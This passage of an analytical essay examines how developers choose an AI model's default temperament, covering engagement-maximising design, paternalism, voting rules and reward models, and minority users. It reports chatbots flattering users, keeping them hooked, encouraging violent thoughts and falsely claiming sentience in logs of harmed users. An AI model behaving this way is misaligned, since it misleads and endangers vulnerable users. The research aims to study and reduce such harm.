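|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Worth talking to for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to leave | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still to leave | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Use doubles whether the assistant becomes worth talking to for longer or just harder to leave, but welfare doubles in the first case and halves in the second. A developer who sees only the length of visits can't tell the two cases apart. If p rises above 0.8, the user gives up the assistant altogether, so the developer would see use climb steadily and then collapse.

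Warmth might make a conversation both harder to leave and more valuable, so a more compelling assistant isn't always worse for its users. Suppose v is 3 + 2p, so each item becomes more valuable as p rises. With q still at 0.5, welfare rises from 4 to a peak of 5 when p is 0.5. But use keeps growing until p is about 0.88, where a visit lasts about 9.5 items and welfare is zero. Some extra warmth would help these users, but a developer who maximised use would add far too much.

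Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most-used version differs from the one that is best for users, the most-used version must either be harder to leave or offer less value per item while holding the reflective self's interest for longer. An assistant that spread one useful answer over five messages would be an example of the second case.

In this model, the kiosk owner might end the visit soon after the balanced answer because it was all they needed. But we can't use the model to answer Infante and colleagues, because it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. In a conversation, unlike a feed, the user also has to write each message, which gives the reflective self more chances to stop.

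### The charge of paternalism

If an adult gives candour a thumbs-down and the developer trains the assistant to be candid anyway, the developer is overruling that adult's view. Calling candour the user's "reflective preference" makes it sound as if the developer is doing what the user wants, whereas a parent who limits a small child's chocolate is at least openly deciding for the child. Infante and colleagues raise a similar concern about Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's proposal to steer people towards options that are better for them "as judged by themselves".

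People can also have good reasons for wanting comfort. Someone who has already signed the lease on a shop may need the courage to open it more than another warning about the risks. Someone who hears plenty of criticism at home may want one place without it, and some of the LGBTQ+ chatbot users described earlier had nowhere else to find support. Like Harsanyi's dying patients, these people might still want comfort after reflecting on it.

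The developer is also a poor judge of what users truly want, because a user's choice may affect its revenue, running costs and risk of a lawsuit, and users can't vote its managers out. This makes its paternalism harder to defend than that of public officials, whose defenders can say that they have no personal stake in a citizen's choice and that voters can remove them. An AI company could dismiss unwelcome ratings as impulsive and accept convenient ones as considered. A company that wanted more use could decide that people, on reflection, value companionship, while one that feared lawsuits could decide that they value caution. Outsiders would struggle to refute either claim, because nobody can observe a reflective preference directly.

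Part of the reply is that users' preferences affect other people. If an assistant supports a user who is in the wrong in a quarrel, the other party is harmed too. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to apologise after affirmation than after criticism. Users can give up only their own interest in hearing the truth, not the other party's interest in their hearing it. This argument doesn't apply to a kiosk owner who is risking only their own money, but it would if half the savings belonged to a partner.

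A default temperament doesn't forbid others, since users can still ask for encouragement, and the developer has to choose some default. In Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example, a cafeteria director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and any arrangement will influence what customers take. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings isn't neutral either, because it gives priority to users' first reactions.

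But the need to choose a default doesn't show that the developer knows best. Because most people probably keep the default, a setting that few of them know about does little to protect their freedom. The reply is weaker when the alternative is harder to find, so a developer who relies on it should tell users plainly what the default is and how to change it.

### Measuring reflective preference

A developer who claims that users would prefer candour on reflection can test this most directly by showing the owner the same answer a month later and asking for a new rating. It wouldn't be enough to find that people who received the balanced answer were glad, because people who received the affirming answer might be glad too, especially if their gamble paid off. The developer would need to assign answers at random and question both groups, including people who had stopped using the product. Giving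 half the participants false reassurance about a real lease would be hard to defend, so the trial should use lower stakes or compare different degrees of bluntness.

Questions about regret are easier to ask. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how long people say they wanted to spend on a service with how long they stayed. In their model, the average excess is p/(1 − p). If users wanted two exchanges on average but had six, the excess is four and p is 0.8. They warn against simply minimising regret, because a product that nobody uses causes no regret.

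Kleinberg and colleagues also propose asking users how satisfied they are after each visit. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the service is probably valuable but hard to leave. Surveys produce far less data than ordinary use, so the researchers would use them mainly to find out when use is a trustworthy signal.

Before sharing any plan, users could also tell the assistant how to respond to a bad one. As a related test for feeds, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people opt in to scheduled breaks. If that number grows as the company makes its product more engaging, the extra use probably makes users worse off.

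Choices made in advance also depend on the circumstances in which people make them. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever the time of delivery. A developer should therefore ask users about temperament on several occasions, including after they have received criticism, and give more weight to answers that stay the same.

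Some of the research on assistants described earlier comes close to these measures. But Conlon and Schwardmann asked for people's choices right after the conversation, Ibrahim and colleagues didn't record how particular advice had turned out, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues learned of regret only when users mentioned it in the chat. None of these researchers later showed people an answer they had rated and asked whether they would still rate it the same way.

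## How the voting rule changes the winner

Even if every preference a developer collects were honest, informed and well considered, users would still disagree, and the developer would need a voting rule to choose a single default. Reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same ballots.

### One trait: the median wins

If users disagree about only one trait, one level of it can beat every other in a majority vote. Suppose five users want warmth levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and each likes other levels less the further they are from that favourite. The median, or middle favourite, is 5. If someone proposes 7 instead, the users at 2, 4 and 5 vote against it. If someone proposes 4, the users at 5, 7 and 9 vote against it. Any other level also loses to 5, because the median user and everyone on the opposite side of the median from the proposal vote against it,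 and together they form a majority.

The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. It assumes that each user has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. A user who wants either a real companion or a plain tool, and dislikes anything in between, doesn't meet this assumption.

### Two traits: majorities can go round in a circle

Now suppose three equal groups of users care about both warmth and correction, meaning how readily the assistant points out mistakes. Easy-going users want warmth of 4 and correction of 2, sociable users want 8 and 4, and exacting users want 4 and 7. The developer has built a clerk (warmth 1, correction 3), a companion (9 and 2) and a coach (6 and 9). The table shows how far each assistant is from what each group wants. In a vote between two assistants, each group chooses the nearer one.

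| Group | Clerk | Companion | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Sociable | 7.1 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Exacting | 5.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

Easy-going and exacting users prefer the clerk to the companion, easy-going and sociable users prefer the companion to the coach, and sociable and exacting users prefer the coach to the clerk. This is a Condorcet cycle: whichever assistant the developer picks, two-thirds of users would prefer one particular alternative, even though each group's preferences are consistent.

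A compromise has the same problem. Taking the median of each trait separately gives 4 and 4, which beats all three assistants. But the easy-going and sociable users would both prefer 5 and 3. The easy-going and exacting users would prefer 4 and 3 to that, and the sociable and exacting users would then vote to go back to 4 and 4.

One response is to require more than a bare majority to change the default. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite. The three groups above don't meet those conditions, since 67% of users prefer 6 and 3 to the average favourite of about 5.3 and 4.3. A higher threshold also makes any existing default harder to replace, even one that the developer chose badly.

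It is hard to say how often users' preferences for temperament form a cycle. If three people each rank three answers at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But the proof assumes that people's rankings are largely random, whereas real tastes follow patterns. A cycle among mediocre answers also does no harm if one good answer beats them all.

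### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this kind of problem extends beyond majority voting. He proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of four conditions. The rule must produce a consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings people submit. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. No single person may dictate the result. The collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

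The theorem doesn't make every vote arbitrary, because a developer can give up one of its conditions and keep the rest. Starr and Kravitz (2009) describe the possibilities in *Salvaging Majority Rule*. Without the ban on dictators, one person's ranking can decide. Without respect for unanimity, a constitution can fix the ranking regardless of how people vote. If everyone's preferences follow the one-trait pattern, majority voting works. And if the order of two options may depend on what people think of a third, a developer can use the Borda count, which gives each option a point for every option a voter ranks below it.

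Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between just two temperaments, where simple majority rule meets all the conditions. It doesn't apply if people report how strongly they feel on a scale that means the same for everyone, either, because it covers only voting rules based on rankings alone.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers who want to avoid dictators and vetoes will generally have to let a third option affect the choice between two others. That still leaves many rules to choose from. In their example, 23 people rank options A, B and C as follows.

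| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three well-regarded voting rules each produce a different winner. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs resolves cycles by ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is A's 12–11 win over B, so B wins.

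### The kiosk vote

Suppose 100 users judge the three answers to the kiosk owner. Fifty-five rank them affirming, balanced, blunt, and 45 rank them balanced, blunt, affirming. The affirming answer wins under pairwise majority because it beats each of the others 55 to 45. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, so the balanced answer wins with 145 points to the affirming answer's 110.

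These rankings don't show how much each user would gain from each answer. Suppose we could measure that on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 | Average value | Borda points | Pairwise contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 110 | 2 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.663 | 145 | 1 |
| Blunt | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.380 | 45 | 0 |

The balanced answer has by far the highest average value. The majority barely prefers the affirming answer to the balanced one, while the minority strongly prefers the balanced one. Pairwise majority gives weak and strong preferences the same weight, and here it picks the answer with the lowest average of the three.

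Borda is not necessarily the better rule, because it can miss the answer with the highest average value. If the values were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for the majority and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55 for the minority, everyone would submit the same rankings as before. Borda would still pick the balanced answer, even though its average would be 0.435 and the affirming answer's would be 0.72.

People also disagree about which result is fairer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Three put blue first, yet Borda picks red, which all five put first or second. The paper calls this result counterintuitive. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda rewards broad acceptability, so it tends to favour compromises over divisive options. Critics reply that it favours bland options over distinctive ones, though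 a developer who wants a default that few people hate may see that as a merit.

Borda's more serious weakness is that the list of options can change the winner. Suppose the list gains a second affirming answer that differs from the first by a word or two, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With four options, a first place is worth 3 points, so the original affirming answer now gets 55 × 3 + 45 × 1 = 210 points and the balanced one gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 3 = 190. The affirming answer now wins, though nobody has changed their mind. Pairwise majority picks the affirming answer with or without the copy.

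One copy is enough to change the winner only because everyone agrees that it is slightly worse than the affirming answer. If people were evenly split between the affirming answer and each copy, it would take eight copies. That would be a lot for a ballot paper, but a language model can write the same reassurance in hundreds of ways.

### Why a reward model ranks answers as Borda does

This weakness matters to developers because ordinary reward models rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming unlimited comparisons, even sampling of all pairs of answers and freedom to give each answer any score.

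The proof depends on what happens at the best fit. If the formula predicted that an answer would win less often overall than it really did, raising its score would improve the fit. The best scores therefore make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one:

average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z))) = share of comparisons that answer y wins

The left side rises with r_y, so an answer that wins a larger share of its comparisons must have a higher score. That share is the Borda count on a different scale. In the kiosk vote, the balanced answer wins 45% of its comparisons with the affirming answer and all of its comparisons with the blunt one, an average of 72.5%. The affirming answer wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other two, and the blunt answer averages 22.5%. Multiplying these averages by 200 gives the Borda points, which are 145, 110 and 45.

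If we set the blunt answer's score at 0, the best fit gives the affirming answer about 0.99 and the balanced one about 1.52. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer the balanced answer to the affirming one, but only 45% do. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, RLHF at β = 1 would produce an assistant that gives the balanced answer 55% of the time, the affirming one 33% and the blunt one 12%.

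If the developer had compared only the affirming and balanced answers, the affirming one would have scored higher. More generally, if each comparison draws two answers at random from a pool, and people split evenly between answers of the same type, the balanced type scores highest only if blunt answers make up more than a tenth of the pool. The majority ranks blunt answers last and nobody ranks them first, but including them raises the balanced type's score because balanced answers beat them easily.

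The developer's starting model usually writes the answers that people vote on. Models may seldom produce a kind of answer that many people want, as Zhang and colleagues found with values. A model that rarely writes blunt answers would bias the kiosk result towards affirmation before anyone voted.

The winner also depends on how the developer processes the data. Some developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. The affirming answer would then come first. If each pair has only one rater, that person's choice is the majority, and there are no split votes to preserve or discard. For that case, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities.

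*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) tested the effect of near-copies using passages that GPT-4o-mini wrote about several topics. Adding near-copies to the data significantly changed the scores that a standard reward model gave to two of the topics, art and romance. The paper's proposed remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then share one answer's weight, and with this weighting the scores in the test hardly changed.

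The remedy requires a measure of how similar two answers are, which is hard to define for temperament. An affirming answer that omits the rent may share nearly all its words with one that mentions the rent in a single clause. A measure based on wording would treat them as copies, although they differ in the one respect that matters to the owner.

### When the scores contradict everyone

A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates each score from features of the text instead of setting it separately. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They found that Bradley-Terry fitting can fail two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise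 majority consistency requires that if some available set of weights would rank every pair of answers as the majority does, the model uses that ranking.

The failure of Pareto optimality is the more surprising, because Borda always respects unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) repeats the counterexample, which we adapt here to enthusiasm and clarity. Three answers have enthusiasm of 2, 1 and 0 and clarity of 1, 1 and 0. Most voters value both features equally, and the rest dislike enthusiasm and don't care about clarity, so the two groups rank the answers in opposite orders. The best compromise puts the middle answer's score exactly halfway between the other two, which requires scoring enthusiasm and ignoring clarity.

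Suppose we add slight variants of each answer, including a version of the third that is a little less enthusiastic and clearer by a larger amount. Most voters prefer this version to the original because the gain in clarity outweighs the loss of enthusiasm, and the rest prefer it because it is less enthusiastic. But the model still ranks it below the original, because its scores depend almost entirely on enthusiasm. The unanimous preference has almost no influence on the fit because the difference between the two versions is so small.

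Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, can fail in the same way. They also show that simple weighted scores respect unanimity when the comparisons cover differences of every kind evenly and all the differences are equally large, but even in this idealised case the scores can contradict the majority. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both the unanimity and majority conditions, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates them less often than Bradley-Terry fitting.

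These proofs show that the failures can happen, not that they are common. Commercial reward models are large networks that also learn which features to use, and a large group of raters will seldom be unanimous. The result is more worrying for a developer who scores answers on a few written principles, such as honesty and kindness, and treats each principle as a voter. With so few voters, unanimity is quite likely, and an answer that is both more honest and kinder could still get a lower score.

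### How much value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far the result of training can fall short of what would be best for users on average. Their measure, distortion, is

distortion = highest achievable average value / average value of the method's result

in the worst case over all possible groups of users, with unlimited data. In the kiosk vote, picking the affirming answer gives a ratio of 0.663/0.375, or about 1.8, while picking the balanced one gives 1.

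They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two of them with a probability that depends on choice sharpness, s:

P(choose x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (value of x − value of y)))

When s is low, people with a mild preference often pick the answer they like less, so the vote partly reflects how strongly people feel. In the kiosk example, the majority values the affirming answer only 0.05 more than the balanced one. At s = 5, the balanced answer would win 68% to 32%. The affirming answer wins only if s is above about 46, when even a slight preference nearly always decides the choice.

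But votes never carry all that information. Suppose that at s = 5 a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Users then split almost exactly 50/50 on every comparison. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others is worth 0.08, but no rule that uses one comparison from each user can identify the special answer.

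Using cases like this, Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K = (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of exactly K. It looks for an assistant whose answers, on average, no rival assistant's answers would beat in a vote, and it does this without scoring answers. RLHF does worse. If there is no limit on how far training can move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most K², and for large s it is at least about s, which is twice K.

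| Choice sharpness s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

Training usually limits how far a model can move from its starting point. Under this limit, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best assistant within the same distance, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound.

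The exponential case arises when the answers that people compare differ from those the assistant can learn to write. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never produces. The other answers' scores then depend on how often each beats the popular one. An answer that a tiny minority loves may beat it slightly more often than one that most people quite like, and so score higher. Because training can't reach the popular answer, the assistant learns to write the minority's favourite instead. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do this badly when the comparisons come from the starting model itself, as they often do.

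These are worst cases, so Nash learning won't always do better for users than RLHF. If people in the kiosk vote always choose the answer they value more, Nash learning gives the affirming answer every time, while RLHF on evenly sampled pairs favours the better one. When majorities form a cycle, Nash learning mixes the options. It would use the clerk, companion and coach a third of the time each, which may be fair but would make the assistant confusing.

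Asking people for more information could help more than changing the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, asking each person to make two comparisons or pick the best of three answers can reveal much more about how a population is divided. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Raters who vote tactically

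So far everyone has voted honestly, but under Borda people can often gain by voting dishonestly. If the 55 kiosk voters who like the affirming answer best pretend to like the balanced one least, the balanced answer falls from 145 points to 90 and the affirming one wins with 110. Only 36 of them would need to do this for the affirming answer to beat the balanced one. The other 45 voters might respond by pretending to like the blunt answer best. If they did, the blunt answer would win with 145 points, although the majority honestly ranks it last and nobody honestly ranks it first.

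People can use similar tactics with ratings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. If the median were used instead, exaggerating would not help, because the median is 6 in both cases.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that one tactical rater can, in the worst case, do almost unlimited damage to one recent training method by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. They also proved that with k raters, any method that fully protects against this by never rewarding dishonesty can deliver as little as 1/k of the achievable average value. This is because, by an older voting theorem, such a method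 must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A rule can also pick a voter at random and follow that person's wishes, an approach that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median for every feature separately. Raters then gain little by lying, and with enough raters and data the result approaches the best average. The method only works if the assistant can combine any level of one feature with any level of another, which is plausible for warmth and correction. The separate medians of 4 and 4 in the three-group example also give raters little to gain by lying, even though a majority would vote to change them.

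Most people who press a thumbs-down button probably aren't trying to shape next year's model. A small team of raters who know how a developer uses their choices, or an organised campaign, is more likely to try. Conitzer and colleagues add that online votes need protection against people who vote several times under different names.

### Why no rule removes a shared bias

Changing the voting rule can't correct a shared bias, because the bias distorts what people want, whereas tactical voting distorts only how they report it on their ballots. If all users favour two points more agreeableness than they would on reflection, the median and the average both rise by two points. If everyone ranks the affirming answer first, any rule that respects unanimity must pick it.

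A voting rule uses only ballots, so it must treat groups with identical ballots alike. Two groups of 100 users could submit the same kiosk rankings for different reasons. In one, the 55 who want encouragement understand the rent, while in the other they have misread the figures. To tell the groups apart, a developer needs other information, such as answers to a question about the rent or the predictions that the surprisingly popular method uses.

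When most but not all voters share the bias, some rules give the rest more influence, as Borda did when the balanced answer won. But that answer won because the list also included a blunt one, and the same rankings would have produced the same winner even if the kiosk had been a sound investment.

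## Users whom the majority's default serves badly

Any single default leaves some users with a temperament they would not have chosen. Most of them lose a little comfort or convenience, but for a few the wrong temperament may be dangerous. A developer can't tell from votes alone which users are at risk.

### Even the most popular model suits a minority

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of many of the stated wishes described earlier, also recorded what people chose in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants received replies to each opening message from up to four models and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In a US sample meant to resemble the country's population, the most successful model was the favourite of only 45% of the people who saw it. Chance alone would have given it about 25%, so it was popular, but most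 of them preferred another model.

Rankings also varied by region. Participants in Africa placed one Mistral model seven ranks higher than the whole sample did, and those in Asia placed a Llama model seven ranks lower. People disagreed even when they had asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people pick one model for everyone. Panels drawn from a single group tended to pick models that suited people outside that group less well. Models picked by 100 white Americans suited the whole population, on average, at least as well as those picked by a representative panel, but they left non-white participants worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

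PRISM is good evidence that no single model pleases most people, but weak evidence about tone. The models differed in knowledge and in what they refused to discuss, and the researchers prompted them all to keep answers to about 50 words. Participants gave lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", which suggests some dislike of an impersonal manner. But such phrases, formatting and refusals together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

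### People who want plainer answers

Some of the clearest requests for directness come from neurodivergent users (people with autism, ADHD, dyslexia and similar conditions). According to *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), these users often find ordinary answers dense, indirect and full of things they have to infer. Many write their own instructions to correct this.

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, interviewed 11 autistic adults about advice from AI models. One wanted answers that were "more direct, straightforward" and concise, and another described the usual style as "word vomit". But they didn't want coldness, and one participant said that "little comfort words aren't horrible". The title is another participant's reaction to a chilly answer written for an autistic user (Spock is the *Star Trek* character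 who suppresses his emotions). For the kiosk owner's question, these participants might well prefer a shorter version of the balanced answer over the blunt one.

Eleven interviews can't show how many autistic people share these wishes. Two of the participants, including the man who mentioned Spock, had never used an AI model. Another participant warned that autistic people are "all so different".

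### People who rely on a gentle manner

Other autistic users value the patience and reassurance of the present style. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT. One person, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words asking for help and got it. Others liked being able to write bluntly without causing offence, or to talk through difficult emotions without overburdening loved ones.

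In the same posts, users also warned about ChatGPT's agreeableness. One told others not to rely on it to diagnose autism because it "is coded to agree with you". Someone who needs an assistant to be patient during a panic may need it to disagree about a diagnosis, so a developer can't choose one level of agreeableness that suits a whole group.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes a similar division among Reddit users. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers. But one user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied figures about illnesses without question and then offered more, which made the anxiety worse. Both studies rely on what people chose to post, so they show that these needs exist but give little idea of how common they are.

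### Differences between countries

Politeness norms vary around the world, but researchers have rarely tested what this means for an assistant's tone. *Mind the Style* (2026), for example, advises designers to consider cultural differences in directness and friendliness but does not study them.

The best experiment so far is in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In its first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76% said they would prefer a more humanlike assistant, so a majority vote would have favoured making it more humanlike for everyone.

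A second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, made a chatbot more humanlike in two ways. One change gave it a name, a human icon, informal language and a less regular typing speed. The other made it warmer and more empathetic, with friendly follow-up questions. Across the six countries combined, these changes left trust unchanged. In Brazil, though, humanlike versions made people trust the chatbot more and feel more inclined to use it again. In Japan, the version with the informal design but no added warmth had the opposite effect.

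The drop appeared in the version without warmth, so it isn't evidence that Japanese users dislike warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the national results exploratory.

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed attitudes in seven countries to chatbots as a source of emotional support. People in the United Kingdom and the United States were the most favourable, and the Dutch were the least. A person can distrust emotional support from a machine whatever its tone, so this result may not reflect the Dutch reputation for directness.

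Giving each country its own default would still leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Zhang and colleagues found large differences in values within all five countries they surveyed.

### People whom affirmation may harm

Agreement can harm a person losing touch with reality much more than an irritating tone can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so these figures can't be added together.

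OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when something is this rare. The estimates also include people who may be in difficulty whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly caused them psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to classify the 391,562 messages in these people's logs, and checked its classifications against a sample they had labelled themselves. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

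Users or their relatives shared these logs because something had gone wrong. The researchers had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the 80% may be typical of long, friendly conversations. The logs show that a chatbot can keep agreeing with a delusional user for thousands of messages, but not whether the agreement caused the delusions, deepened them or merely accompanied them.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

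OpenAI has twice had to decide what it owed a small group of users attached to one model's manner. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. GPT-4o came back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

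On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it did. One reason the company gave was that GPT-4o's daily share of users had fallen to 0.1%, as most people now used GPT-5.2. The other was that newer models offered what GPT-4o's admirers had asked for, including a better personality, more support for creative work, a "Friendly" style and the warmth and enthusiasm controls mentioned earlier.

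According to OpenAI, these users said they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth and needed time to move work such as developing creative ideas off the model. The new settings did not satisfy all of them. Three days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* on people making their own replacements.

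The figure of 0.1% understates the demand because, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers had the model menu. If, say, one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each person.

OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4o was less safe. The model had received the sycophantic update of April 2025, and OpenAI had said GPT-5 was less sycophantic and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. In October 2025, clinicians compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. OpenAI had defined which answers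 counted as undesired.

The January announcement didn't use this argument. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to outside developers, which suggests that safety was not the whole reason for retiring it. If the reason was low use, the decision weighed a minority's taste against the cost of maintaining an old model, and a company may reasonably stop supporting a product that few people choose. If the reason was safety, the number of people choosing GPT-4o was irrelevant. The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is about the same as the share who chose GPT-4o on a given day, and nobody would call the first group too small to matter.

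### Raising the worst-off group

A developer who wants to help minorities could start by recruiting raters who resemble the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes using representative panels because existing raters are often whoever was easy to recruit. Such a panel gives each group its share of votes, but if a group makes up 10% of users, the other 90% will still outvote it.

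A reward model can serve a minority even worse than the group's share of votes would suggest. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on choices from two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
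|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than a coin toss would, because it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to people who often wanted the opposite.

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy begins by sorting raters into groups without asking who they are. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. Training then looks for the assistant that maximises

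the lowest average score that any group gives it

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each step, the method finds the group that is currently worst off and adjusts the assistant in that group's favour.

In one test, a small model wrote film reviews for an 80% majority that wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority that wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. In tests with a larger model, the new method's answers beat the starting model's answers 56% to 60% of the time by the minority's standards. Ordinary RLHF trained on a 10-to-1 mix did so only 45% to 46% of the time. By the majority's standards, the new method did no worse than ordinary RLHF trained on that mix.

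These results are encouraging, but a review can easily be both positive and short, whereas an assistant can't praise the kiosk plan while advising against it. The tests with the larger model also used GPT-4 in place of human raters, and simulated people with consistent tastes are easier to sort than real ones.

Suppose that 90% of users and the other 10% value the three kiosk answers as follows, on a common scale from 0 to 1.

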